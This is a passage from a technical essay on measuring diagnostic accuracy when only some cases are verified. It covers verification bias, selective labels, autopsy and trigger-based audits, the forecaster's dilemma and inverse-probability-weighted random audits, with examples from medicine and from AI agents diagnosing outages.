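An evaluator can calculate the best and worst cases without assuming anything about the unchecked outages. Engineers confirmed 192 of the 300 "change" verdicts and left 60 unchecked, so between 192 and 252 were right. They left 630 of the other 700 verdicts unchecked and found 7 missed changes among the rest, so between 7 and 637 changes were missed.

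Sensitivity is lowest, at 192/(192 + 637) or 23.2 percent, if the agent caught as few changes as possible and missed as many as possible. In the opposite case it is highest, at 252/(252 + 7) or 97.3 percent. Specificity can be anywhere from 36.8 to 93.5 percent. The predictive values also become uncertain. For "change" verdicts the range is 64 to 84 percent, which is still useful because engineers checked most of them. For the other verdicts it is 9 to 99 percent.

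These ranges are wide, but the data still rule out some pairs of values within them. The uncorrected figures, 96.5 percent sensitivity and 56.8 percent specificity, each fall within their own range, but they cannot both be true of the 1,000 outages. A sensitivity of 96.5 percent would leave at most nine missed changes among the 700. At least 691 of those verdicts would then be right, which would put specificity above 86 percent. Arifin and Yusof describe how to plot every pair of sensitivity and specificity values consistent with the data, so that readers can see which pairs are impossible.

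Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, prove results of this kind for a harder question. They ask whether an algorithm is on the frontier between accuracy and fairness, meaning that no alternative can improve accuracy for either of two groups, or fairness between them, without making another of these worse. When outcomes are missing at random, unlimited data would determine the frontier exactly. When nothing is known about why outcomes are missing, even unlimited data would determine only a region that contains the frontier, at least for the measures of accuracy and fairness they analyze. Even then, they can sometimes construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

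A similar result holds for outages. The share of all 1,000 verdicts that were right could be anything from 25.5 to 94.5 percent, but engineers can still tell whether a new version of the agent is better by checking only the outages on which the two versions disagree. Suppose the versions disagree on 50. The only question is whether a change was to blame, so exactly one version is right each time. If the new version is right on 35 of the 50, it is right on 20 more outages than the old one overall, because both versions gave the same verdicts on the other 950.

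### Selective labels and lenient judges

An outcome can go unseen because nobody looked for it or because an earlier decision prevented it. A judge who refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have committed another crime if released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and others formalized this as the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that, as a result, the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is meant to improve. Medical treatment can hide outcomes in the same way, as *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) argues for patients in intensive care after a cardiac arrest.

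Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random. The most lenient judge hears 1,000 defendants and releases 900. A stricter judge hears another 1,000 and releases 700, of whom 56 commit a crime. To test a model at the stricter judge's release rate, the evaluator starts with the lenient judge's 900 releases, removes the 200 that the model rates as most dangerous, and counts the crimes among the remaining 700, whose outcomes the court already knows. If there were 42 crimes, the model did better than the stricter judge.

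Contraction works only if the two judges see similar defendants, which random assignment ensures, and the lenient judge has heard enough cases to give a stable count. The model must also detain all 100 defendants whom that judge detained, because nobody knows what they would have done if released. For the same reason, the method cannot evaluate a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge.

In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2025) call contraction a heuristic and replace it with a formal analysis that also applies to engineers on call. Suppose two engineers each receive 350 of the 700 "something else" verdicts at random. The first checks 10 and finds 2 wrong, while the second checks 60 and finds 5 wrong. Together they have the same 70 checks and 7 errors as before, but the second engineer checked 50 more verdicts than the first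 and found 3 more errors, which suggests an error rate of 6 percent instead of 10.

The formula of Chen, Li and Mao gives this same 6 percent as the share of all 700 verdicts that are wrong. They prove that the formula is correct if and only if a verdict's chance of being wrong is uncorrelated with how much the assigned engineer affects its chance of being checked. They consider that assumption overly strong, and it looks false here. The first engineer found errors in 20 percent of checks and the second in only 6 percent of the extra checks, so the verdicts that neither would check are probably wrong even less often.

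Even without the assumption, random assignment narrows the range of possible error rates a little. Both engineers received verdicts of about the same quality, so limits on the error rate in one engineer's batch also apply to the other's. The second engineer found 5 errors and left 290 verdicts unchecked, so the error rate is between 1.4 and 84 percent. Pooling all 700 verdicts gives a wider range, from 1 to 91 percent. If a third engineer checked every verdict they received, the range would shrink to a single figure, apart from sampling error. The most thorough engineer therefore has the same role here as the most lenient judge in contraction.

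On-call rotas may not satisfy these conditions, because managers often send difficult outages to senior engineers, who may also check more cases. The engineers must also all apply the same standard when they check, but physicians judging whether better care could have prevented a death often applied different ones.

### A heart model that fails on untested patients

Verification bias can make a model look good even when it fails on untested patients. In Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer's *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), models that performed well on tested patients ranked untested patients in roughly the wrong order. The researchers trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The models predicted which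 patients would have an artery opened or bypassed within ten days, as a stand-in for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart).

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Among catheterized patients, the three models had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.77. Untested patients had no diagnosis from catheterization, so the researchers used major cardiovascular events within 30 days as the outcome instead. On these patients the models had AUCs between 0.38 and 0.48, which is worse than guessing.

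Schubert and colleagues attribute this to how doctors choose whom to test. Some forms of acute coronary syndrome, such as unstable angina, can leave the ECG looking normal. Doctors usually catheterize a patient with a normal ECG only if something else is worrying, such as the symptoms or a blood test, and neither of these is an input to the model. Suppose there are 1,000 patients with a normal ECG, of whom 100 have the disease, and 1,000 with an abnormal ECG, of whom 300 have it. Of the patients with a normal ECG, doctors test 90 of the 100 who are ill, because of their symptoms, and 90 of the 900 who are not. Of the patients with an abnormal ECG, doctors test nine in ten, whether or not they are ill.

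| Patients with the disease | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Tested | 90 of 180 (50%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
| Untested | 10 of 820 (1%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

A model trained on the tested patients would correctly learn that a normal ECG means higher risk among them, but for everyone else it means lower risk. More data from tested patients would only reinforce the wrong ranking.

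Weighting does not help if it uses only the ECG. The 180 tested patients with a normal ECG would then stand for all 1,000, but half of those 180 would still be ill. The missing-at-random assumption fails because, among patients with the same ECG, being tested still depends on whether the patient is ill. In simulations, Schubert and colleagues found that weighting prevented the reversal when it used the true chance of being tested, including the doctors' extra information, but not when it used only the model's input. The reversal also required both selective testing and a good number of cases that the ECG cannot reveal. When testing was fully selective, the model did worse than chance once such cases made up about 35 to 40 percent of the positives.

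The study's main comparison changes both the patients and the outcome, because it uses cardiovascular events as the outcome for untested patients, and these events can have causes other than a missed coronary syndrome. A second experiment makes the change of outcome a less likely explanation for the result. The researchers trained separate models for different forms of the disease, using data from a hospital in Chongqing, China, and applied them to the same untested patients. A model trained to detect heart attacks from a blocked artery, which usually show on an ECG, scored 0.71 at predicting cardiovascular events. A model trained to detect unstable angina scored 0.31. Among the tenth of patients with the lowest risk scores from the unstable angina model, 34.3 percent had an event, compared with 5.7 percent of those with the highest scores.

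Something similar could happen to an agent that reads logs. If engineers investigate outages with clean logs only when customers complain, the ones they investigate will be unusually serious, and an agent trained on them could learn to treat clean logs as a bad sign. Evaluators could check for this using an outcome that is also known for unchecked outages, such as whether the same failure returns within a week. This measure would be crude, as cardiovascular events were, but it could show whether the agent's ranking had reversed.

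### Biopsy for some, follow-up for the rest

In differential verification, everyone is checked, but the verdict decides how. This is normal in cancer screening, where a woman with a suspicious mammogram may have a biopsy, while a woman with a clear one goes home and is counted as healthy if no cancer appears within a set time. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) used this reference standard, requiring tissue examination for cancers and at least 12 months without cancer for negative results.

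The weaker check on negative results makes the test look better. Suppose 100 women in a screening program have cancer, and the mammograms catch 70. Of the 30 missed cancers, only 12 cause symptoms before the follow-up ends. The researchers will count 82 cancers and report a sensitivity of 85 percent instead of 70 percent. They will also count the other 18 women as correctly cleared. Evaluations of outage diagnoses have the same problem if engineers test "change" verdicts by running the release again but accept "something else" verdicts whenever the outage does not return.

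Some studies do not follow up the negatives at all. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies of AI in mammography screening, covering about a million examinations. Only seven studies linked the negative results to a cancer registry, and the reviewers name verification bias as the main limitation. (Elsewhere they credit eleven studies with including cancers that appeared between screenings, which is hard to reconcile with that count.)

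Most of these studies simulated screening with old mammograms, which biases the results against the AI. If the AI flags a mammogram that radiologists cleared years earlier, there is no biopsy to check it against. Without a registry, researchers cannot tell whether the AI found a cancer or raised a false alarm. Sossavi and colleagues found that screening with AI detected 1.01 times as many cancers as screening without it. In a simulation that counts only cancers found at the original screening, that ratio could hardly exceed 1, however good the AI was.

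### The MASAI trial

A randomized trial avoids this, because doctors act on the AI's findings as they happen. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one, AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers, while in the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

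There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to call AI-supported screening "non-inferior" if the interval excluded an increase of more than 20 percent, which it narrowly did. The result is good evidence that AI did not make interval cancers much more common, but it does not show that AI made them rarer.

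Randomization makes this comparison fair without a biopsy for every woman with a clear mammogram. Because the women were assigned at random, the groups should contain about the same number of cancers of every kind, including those too slow to appear within two years. Follow-up will miss some cancers in both groups, but the difference in interval cancers still reflects how radiologists read the mammograms.

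The sensitivity figures are harder to interpret. Gommers and colleagues report 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, where sensitivity is the share of cancers found at screening out of all those found at screening or in the interval. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the numbers found at screening as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Adding the interval cancers gives totals of about 8.0 and 6.8. If the two groups had the same rate of cancer, the group without AI had at least one more cancer per 1,000 women that neither screening nor two years of follow-up had revealed. Counting those as missed would lower its sensitivity to about 63 percent. The AI group's sensitivity would also fall if follow-up missed some of its cancers.

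There is also an error in the other direction, because an interval cancer does not always mean the mammogram was misread. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancer and classified them as false negatives, mammograms with minimal signs or true negatives. A cancer that was not visible at screening still lowers the measured sensitivity.

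Two years of follow-up cannot show whether finding the extra cancers did any good. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a confidence interval for that change, from a decrease of 0.70 to an increase of 0.28. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding them early may save lives. Others would never have caused harm, and detecting these is called overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026) cites a British estimate that 11 to 19 percent of diagnoses in mammography screening are overdiagnoses, depending on the method.

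Most of MASAI's extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which Bertolaccini and colleagues think suggests a real benefit. This is weak evidence, since a harmless cancer could fit the same description. Longer follow-up would be more informative. If AI only found dangerous cancers sooner, the group screened without it should catch up in later years as those cancers appear. If the gap never closes, some of the extra diagnoses were probably unnecessary. According to Sánchez, none of MASAI's three published analyses included overdiagnosis or breast cancer deaths as outcomes.

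## Audits that start from a bad outcome

Many reviews of diagnoses begin because something went wrong later. A patient dies or comes back to the emergency department two days after doctors sent them home, an outage returns, or a customer complains. Someone then reads the record to find out whether the original diagnosis was wrong. In these audits, what happened after the diagnosis determines which cases people check.

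Audits of this kind find errors efficiently. Suppose an agent diagnoses 1,000 outages and gets 100 wrong. Forty of the 1,000 outages return within a week, and engineers who review those 40 find 24 misdiagnoses. A random sample of 40 outages would contain about four.

The engineers cannot turn this into an error rate, though. Dividing 24 by 40 gives 60 percent, which is six times the true figure. Dividing 24 by 1,000 gives 2.4 percent, which is only a minimum, because the other 76 errors did not lead to a second outage. To get from 24 errors to 100, the engineers would need to know that 24 percent of wrong diagnoses lead to a repeat, and they cannot learn that from the 40 reviews. They would find the same 24 errors if the agent had made 50 wrong diagnoses with a repeat rate of 48 percent, or 400 with a repeat rate of 6 percent. The Begg-Greenes correction does not help either, because the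 unchecked results are not missing at random. An audit of repeat outages is more likely to check wrong diagnoses than correct ones, which is why it is useful.

### Autopsies and the deaths nobody examined

Medicine has the longest experience with such audits, because pathologists have long compared diagnoses made during life with autopsy findings. They usually grade the differences with a scheme that Lee Goldman and colleagues published in 1983. The table gives the version of these classes used in *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings* (Rusu, Lavis and colleagues, 2021), a study of 437 autopsies from a Belgian hospital's intensive care unit.

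| Class | What the doctors missed | Autopsies |
|---|---|---|
| I | A major diagnosis that would have changed treatment and led to a cure or longer survival | 10 (2.3%) |
| II | A major diagnosis that would probably not have changed the patient's care | 34 (7.8%) |
| III | A minor diagnosis linked to the final illness but not directly to the cause of death | 6 (1.4%) |
| IV | A minor, unrelated diagnosis that might eventually have mattered | 51 (11.7%) |
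| V | Nothing | 336 (76.9%) |

Class I is less reliable than it looks because it depends on a counterfactual judgment. A pathologist can see a blood clot in the lung but has to judge whether treatment would have saved the patient. According to AHRQ's *Autopsy as an Outcome and Performance Measure*, a review for the US government's health-care research agency, the reproducibility of such judgments is likely to be fair to moderate at best. Even the diagnosis itself remains uncertain in 1 to 5 percent of technically adequate autopsies.

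Shojania and Burton, who worked on that review, summarize its results from 53 sets of autopsies, performed between 1959 and 1999, in *The Persistent Value of the Autopsy* (2004). The median rate of major errors (classes I and II) was 23.5 percent, and rates ranged from 4.1 to 49.8 percent. The median for class I errors alone was 9.0 percent. These are shares of the deaths that pathologists examined, and by then American hospitals performed autopsies on only about one in twenty patients who died of natural causes. If doctors mostly ask for an autopsy when a death puzzles them, the error rate among all deaths must be lower.

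To estimate how much lower the error rate would be if hospitals autopsied every patient who died, the researchers used the wide variation in autopsy rates between hospitals. They fitted a regression of the error rate on the autopsy rate, adjusting for year, country and kind of patients, and extended the curve to an autopsy rate of 100 percent. According to AHRQ, each ten-percentage-point rise in the autopsy rate was associated with a relative fall of 12 percent in major errors. For an American hospital in 2000, the estimated error rate was 24.4 percent at an autopsy rate of 5 percent and 8.4 percent at 100 percent.

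Suppose such a hospital has 1,000 deaths and performs 50 autopsies. Those autopsies would reveal about 12 major errors, but autopsying all 1,000 patients would reveal 84. The other 72 errors are among the 950 patients who were not autopsied, even though their error rate is lower, at about 7.6 percent.

In *Overestimation of clinical diagnostic performance caused by low necropsy rates*, Shojania, Burton and colleagues used this method to correct the sensitivity of diagnosis for particular diseases. In one study of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, doctors had diagnosed 77 patients in life and pathologists had found another 6 after death, which suggests a sensitivity of 77/83, or 93 percent. But the hospital performed autopsies on only 14 percent of the patients who died. If it had chosen them at random, the 6 missed cases would imply about 43 among all the deaths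 (6/0.14). The regression put the rate of major errors at 26 percent for a hospital with that autopsy rate and 10 percent for one that autopsied everyone who died, so the researchers multiplied 43 by 10/26, which gave about 16 missed cases and a corrected sensitivity of 82 percent.

This correction rests on comparisons between hospitals, and hospitals that perform many autopsies may differ from the rest in other ways. Berlin before reunification offers a rough test. In 1988, pathologists examined 96.6 percent of the patients who died at the university hospital in the East and 44.5 percent at the one in the West. If the correction were right, the eastern rate of major errors should have been much lower, perhaps half the western one. Wittschieber, Klauschen and colleagues (2012), in *Who Is at Risk for Diagnostic Discrepancies?*, found no significant difference. The western patients were about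 ten years older on average and the two health systems differed, which could have hidden the effect. But AHRQ also found that doctors are poor at predicting which autopsies will reveal something. If they choose almost at random, the correction removes too many missed cases. With all 43 counted, the sensitivity for aortic dissection would be 64 percent.

The curve also describes an average hospital, and individual hospitals can differ greatly from it. Rusu and colleagues cite a projection that 6.3 percent of intensive care deaths would show a class I error if pathologists examined all of them. Their own unit examined about half and found a rate of 2.3 percent. The estimates are also unstable at very low autopsy rates. For tuberculosis in San Francisco, Shojania and colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 42 percent if hospitals had examined 3 percent of the dead, and 68 percent if they had examined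 5 percent. (Their discussion gives 68 and 77 percent for the same comparison.) They did not know the actual autopsy rate because the original study had not reported it.

Even an autopsy after every death would not give a hospital's diagnostic error rate, because most misdiagnosed patients survive. AHRQ describes autopsy findings as "a numerator, but not a denominator", since the denominator is every patient treated. After an extensive search, AHRQ's reviewers found only five conditions for which studies had also followed the survivors.

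### Electronic triggers and language models

Hospitals can also use automatic rules, called electronic triggers, to search their records for warning signs in patients who are still alive. In *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers*, Marks, Gibney and colleagues (2026) applied two triggers at nine hospitals in Massachusetts. One selects patients who went home from the emergency department and were admitted to hospital within 72 hours. The other selects patients who went from the emergency department to an ordinary ward and needed intensive care within 24 hours.

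The researchers sampled 288 of these cases. Two emergency physicians read each record independently and judged whether, given the evidence, there had been a missed opportunity for a correct or timely diagnosis, even if the patient came to no harm. They settled disagreements by discussion or with a third reviewer.

| | Returned within 72 hours | Moved to intensive care within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
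| Cases reviewed | 191 | 97 |
| Missed opportunities | 21 (11.0%) | 18 (18.6%) |
| Reading time by one physician for each one found | 45.5 minutes | 26.9 minutes |

Marks and colleagues then gave the same records to six language models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 28 of the 39 missed opportunities, along with 103 cases in which the physicians had found none. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini flagged only 10 of the 39, yet it agreed with individual physicians more than any other model did. Its average agreement was 0.75 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic similar to kappa but better suited to rare findings. That was close to the 0.78 agreement among physicians. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest agreement, at 0.31.

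Missed opportunities were uncommon, so a model can agree with physicians most of the time by rarely flagging anything. A program that always answered "no" would have matched the final label in 249 of the 288 cases (86.5 percent), while the physicians' independent answers matched each other in 81.9 percent. Agreement with experts is therefore a poor way to choose a screening tool for rare errors.

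Marks and colleagues estimate that the models could have cut one physician's reading time from 24 hours to 12.2 while catching at least 80 percent of the missed opportunities. This is probably optimistic, because they picked the best model and cut-off for each trigger using the same cases on which they measured the saving. The 80 percent also refers only to cases that a trigger had already selected, so it leaves out patients whose doctors missed a diagnosis and who then recovered or died at home.

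### Looking back from a stroke, and forward from a symptom

Billing records cover far more patients than physicians could review, and with enough records, researchers can estimate errors without judging any single case. They pair a disease with a symptom that doctors often wrongly attribute to something harmless, such as stroke with dizziness. *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* (Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues, 2014) examined visits that preceded 187,188 stroke admissions in nine American states. In 12.7 percent of admissions, an emergency department had sent the patient home within the previous 30 days with a diagnosis unrelated to stroke. In 1.2 percent of all admissions, that diagnosis was a benign headache or dizziness.

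Some of these earlier visits must have been coincidences, so the researchers looked at when they happened. Visits for headache or dizziness clustered in the few days before the stroke, as expected if many were for early symptoms of it. Visits for back or abdominal pain were spread evenly over the month. Visits for most other complaints also clustered, so 1.2 percent underestimates missed strokes, while 12.7 percent includes the coincidences.

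In *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025) estimated how many emergency department visits had preceded a diagnosis by coincidence and subtracted them. They used records from Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people. They gave a comparison group of beneficiaries with similar medical risk scores random dates in the same season, then counted how many had gone home from an emergency department shortly before their date. Of 122,289 stroke admissions, 9.7 percent followed such a visit within 30 days. The background rate was 4.0 percent, so doctors had missed an estimated 5.7 percent of the strokes.

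The subtraction assumes that, without the missed strokes, these patients would have visited emergency departments as often as the comparison group. But someone about to have a stroke may already be in worse health than the risk score indicates, and may have gone in for a problem that the doctors diagnosed correctly. The 5.7 percent would then be too high. On the other hand, Lin and colleagues left out visits on the day of admission or the day before, because many were transfers between hospitals. This probably excluded some real misses, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate also depends on the length of the window. For all ten conditions they studied, it was 3.2 percent with a window of 9 days and 5.3 percent with 30.

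Starting from hospital admissions can also produce misleading comparisons. Among patients with a spontaneous brain hemorrhage, 31.5 percent of those with an earlier visit died within 30 days, compared with 37.5 percent of those without one. Doctors probably tend to miss the milder bleeds, and patients who die at home after a missed hemorrhage never appear among the admissions, so the lower death rate is not evidence that being sent home protected patients.

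The same pairing can be studied forward, from the symptom to the disease. Suppose emergency departments send home 10,000 people with a diagnosis of benign dizziness, and 30 of them have a stroke in the next month. Later in the year, the same group has about 5 strokes a month. The excess of 25 suggests that at least 0.25 percent of the benign diagnoses were wrong. Looking forward estimates the share of reassuring diagnoses that were wrong (one minus their predictive value), whereas looking back from strokes estimates the share of strokes that doctors missed (one minus sensitivity). The forward method starts from everyone who received the diagnosis, so it has the denominator that a bad-outcome audit lacks. However, it still misses errors that led to no recorded stroke.

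An evaluator could treat outages the same way. Looking forward, the evaluator would take every alert that an agent dismissed as harmless, count the outages on the same service over the next day, and subtract the number on comparable days without a dismissed alert.

### Random record review and hindsight

Reviewers can avoid selection by outcome if they draw records at random. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) did this for general internal medicine at one large and four smaller Swiss hospitals. Two internists found at least one diagnostic error in 52 of 347 patients, or 15 percent. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues, 2021) found missed opportunities in 89 of 2,057 English general practice consultations, or 4.3 percent.

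These rates do not show that general practitioners diagnose better than hospital doctors. The Swiss reviewers judged whole hospital stays, with a median length of five days or more, and counted a patient if any diagnosis during the stay was wrong or late. The English reviewers judged single consultations, about half of which involved no new diagnosis. Among those that did, the rate was roughly 8 percent. Hospital patients are also sicker, and more of them have several illnesses that can mask one another.

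The measured error rate depends just as much on how reviewers settle disagreements. In the Swiss study, both internists independently found an error in only 18 patients, which would give a rate of 5.2 percent. They disagreed on another 48, and 32 of those were counted as errors after discussion with senior colleagues. In the English study, both doctors independently flagged only 35 consultations (1.7 percent), while at least one of them flagged 207 (10 percent). The published rate of 4.3 percent includes the consultations where both agreed on an error after discussion, even if they rated it only as "possible".

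The Swiss 15 percent can't be compared directly with the 11.0 and 18.6 percent from the electronic triggers, because Marks and colleagues asked about the diagnosis in one emergency visit, not a whole hospital stay. The similar figures therefore don't show that triggers hardly help. Marks and colleagues would have had to review a random sample of visits that had not set off the trigger, at the same hospitals and by the same rules, to find out how much it concentrates errors.

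Random selection does not remove hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning what it was. A doctor who knows that a dizzy patient had a stroke will read "slightly unsteady" in the notes as an obvious clue. If the patient recovered, the doctor may overlook the same words. Audits that start from bad outcomes are the most prone to this bias, because every reviewer knows that something went wrong. The physicians in the trigger study could read the later hospital records without restriction, and the English reviewers saw at least nine months of notes after each consultation.

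Reviewers need this later information to decide whether the diagnosis was wrong, since it often shows what the patient really had. But it also distorts their judgment of whether a competent doctor would have got it right at the time. Marx and colleagues had their reviewers read each record in chronological order, starting with what was known at admission. A stricter version would make reviewers write down their own diagnosis before reading on. This is easier with an AI agent than with a doctor if the system has saved exactly what the agent saw. A reviewer can then diagnose an outage from the same logs before learning what the agent concluded or what happened next.

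### The forecaster's dilemma

Selecting cases by outcome also changes which answers earn a good score, even when reviewers judge every case correctly. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) use the case in *Forecaster's Dilemma* to show that forecasters who are judged only after disasters do best by always predicting disaster.

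The proof is short. Let *S*(*f*, *y*) be a proper score, the loss for reporting the probabilities *f* when the outcome is *y*. Suppose reviewers multiply each loss by a weight *w*(*y*) that depends on the outcome. A forecaster who believes that each outcome has probability *g*(*y*) then expects a loss of

Σ *w*(*y*) *g*(*y*) *S*(*f*, *y*).

Let *c* be the sum of *w*(*y*)*g*(*y*) over all outcomes. Dividing the expected loss by *c* does not change which report is best, and it turns the products *w*(*y*)*g*(*y*) into probabilities. The result is the ordinary expected score for someone who believes those probabilities. Since *S* is proper, the best report is *w*(*y*)*g*(*y*)/*c* rather than the forecaster's real belief *g*(*y*). If the weight is 1 for a disaster and 0 for anything else, the best report gives disaster a probability of 1.

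Suppose an agent believes that a certain kind of alert has a 10 percent chance of turning into an outage. The table shows the agent's expected Brier loss.

| Reported chance of an outage | Scored on every alert | Scored only after outages |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0 |

Adding a few alerts that didn't lead to an outage to the review is not enough. If engineers score every alert that did and one in twenty of the others, then take an unweighted average, an agent that sees a 10 percent chance of an outage scores best by reporting 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69 percent.

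Lerch and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation. One forecaster makes the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to each of that forecaster's predictions. Over all cases, the mean squared error is 0.67 for the good forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On the highest 5 percent of outcomes alone, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. This reversal disappears when outcomes are easy to predict because the available information nearly determines them.

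This problem can arise even if the agent isn't trained on these scores. Suppose a team reads an agent's work only when an alert it dismissed has turned into an outage, and rewrites its instructions after each review. Each time, the team will have reason to think the agent should have taken the alert more seriously, and it will never see the harm a false alarm does. After enough rewriting, the agent will escalate nearly everything. Something like this may already have happened in medicine. Doctors often miss spinal abscesses, and Lin and colleagues cite evidence that efforts to catch more of them led to more testing but no better diagnosis.

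The simplest fix is to score every forecast, including those after which nothing happened. If that is too much work, engineers can check a random sample of the quiet cases and use inverse-probability weighting. In the example above, each sampled quiet alert would count twenty times, and the agent would again get its best expected score by reporting 10 percent.

Calibration checks need a similar change. Evaluators should group cases by what the forecaster predicted, not by what happened, as Tichy (2023) explains in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*. A supermarket that looks only at products with no sales on a given day will find that even good forecasts for them were too high, because nobody can forecast negative sales. Similarly, for alerts that became outages, an agent's average estimated probability of an outage should be below 100 percent unless outages are perfectly predictable.

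Evaluators who care most about severe failures can emphasize them and still use a proper score. Lerch and colleagues describe one such score, the censored likelihood score. Suppose a team mainly wants its agent to distinguish between kinds of security breach. For one outage, the agent gives 6 percent to a stolen password, 4 percent to a software flaw and 90 percent to causes other than a breach. If the cause was a stolen password, the loss is −ln 0.06, or 2.81. If there was no breach, the loss is −ln 0.90, or 0.11, because the score uses only the total probability of all non-breach causes. An agent that always blamed a breach would lose heavily on the ordinary outages. In the simulation, this score put the good forecaster back ahead of the extremist. But when Lerch and colleagues tested how reliably different scores pick out the better of two forecasts, the ordinary logarithmic score, applied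 to every case, often did better than the scores designed to emphasize extremes.

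## Random audits with known selection probabilities

Verification bias and the forecaster's dilemma both arise when something connected with the truth, such as an engineer's private doubt or a second outage, influences which verdicts people check. An evaluator can prevent this with a random audit. The evaluator gives every verdict a chance of selection and records that probability, a computer draws cases at random with those probabilities, and engineers check every case drawn.

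The Begg-Greenes correction assumed that results were missing at random. A random audit makes that assumption true by design, because the random draw is unrelated to which verdicts are wrong. With the same number of checks, however, it would not have narrowed the wide confidence interval around the corrected sensitivity of 77.4 percent.

Every verdict needs some chance of selection, however small. If people never review the cases a judge is confident about, they cannot learn how often it is wrong about them. Some review schemes concentrate on the cases that look most doubtful, as *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) does to correct an LLM judge's choices between pairs of answers. This uses reviewers' time well if the goal is better labels.

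### Weighting by the chance of selection

Let π*ᵢ* be the chance that the lottery selects verdict *i*. Let *Rᵢ* be 1 if it does and 0 if not, and let *Yᵢ* be 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. For *N* verdicts, the inverse-probability-weighted estimate of accuracy is

(1/*N*) Σ *RᵢYᵢ*/π*ᵢ*.

Engineers need to know *Yᵢ* only for the audited verdicts, since *Rᵢ* is 0 for the rest. Over many repetitions of the lottery, *Rᵢ* averages π*ᵢ*, so each term averages *Yᵢ* and the whole estimate averages the true accuracy. For example, a right verdict with a one-in-ten chance of selection adds 10 to the sum one time in ten and nothing otherwise, which averages 1. Because the *Yᵢ* are fixed in the proof, the result holds whatever causes the wrong verdicts, even if similar verdicts go wrong together.

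### Splitting 200 audits

Suppose engineers can audit only 200 of the 1,000 outages. Suppose the earlier estimates are also correct, so 80 percent of the 300 "change" verdicts and 90 percent of the 700 others are right, and overall accuracy is 87 percent. With a simple random sample, the standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13/200), or 2.38 percentage points, and a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 4.7 points either way.

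The engineers could instead run a separate lottery for each type of verdict and weight the results by that type's share of all verdicts, *W*. If a proportion *p* of a type's verdicts are right, their outcomes have a standard deviation *S* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)), and auditing *n* of them contributes *W*²*S*²/*n* to the variance of the estimate. Neyman allocation minimizes the total variance by making the number of audits of each type proportional to *W* × *S*. Here *S* is 0.4 for "change" verdicts and 0.3 for the others, so *W* × *S* is 0.12 and 0.21, and the best split is 73 and 127 audits.

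| Design | "Change" verdicts audited | Other verdicts audited | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 100 | 100 | 2.42 points |
| Simple random sample | about 60 | about 140 | 2.38 points |
| Proportional split | 60 | 140 | 2.36 points |
| Best split | 73 | 127 | 2.33 points |

(Correcting for the fact that the lottery never draws the same verdict twice would shrink all of these by about a tenth.)

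The best split saves only about seven audits. A proportional split prevents drawing too many verdicts of one type by chance, which matters only if the types differ a lot in accuracy. Moving audits from one type to another helps only if their standard deviations differ a lot. Here the accuracies and the standard deviations each differ by just 0.1, so each step reduces the variance by less than 2 percent.

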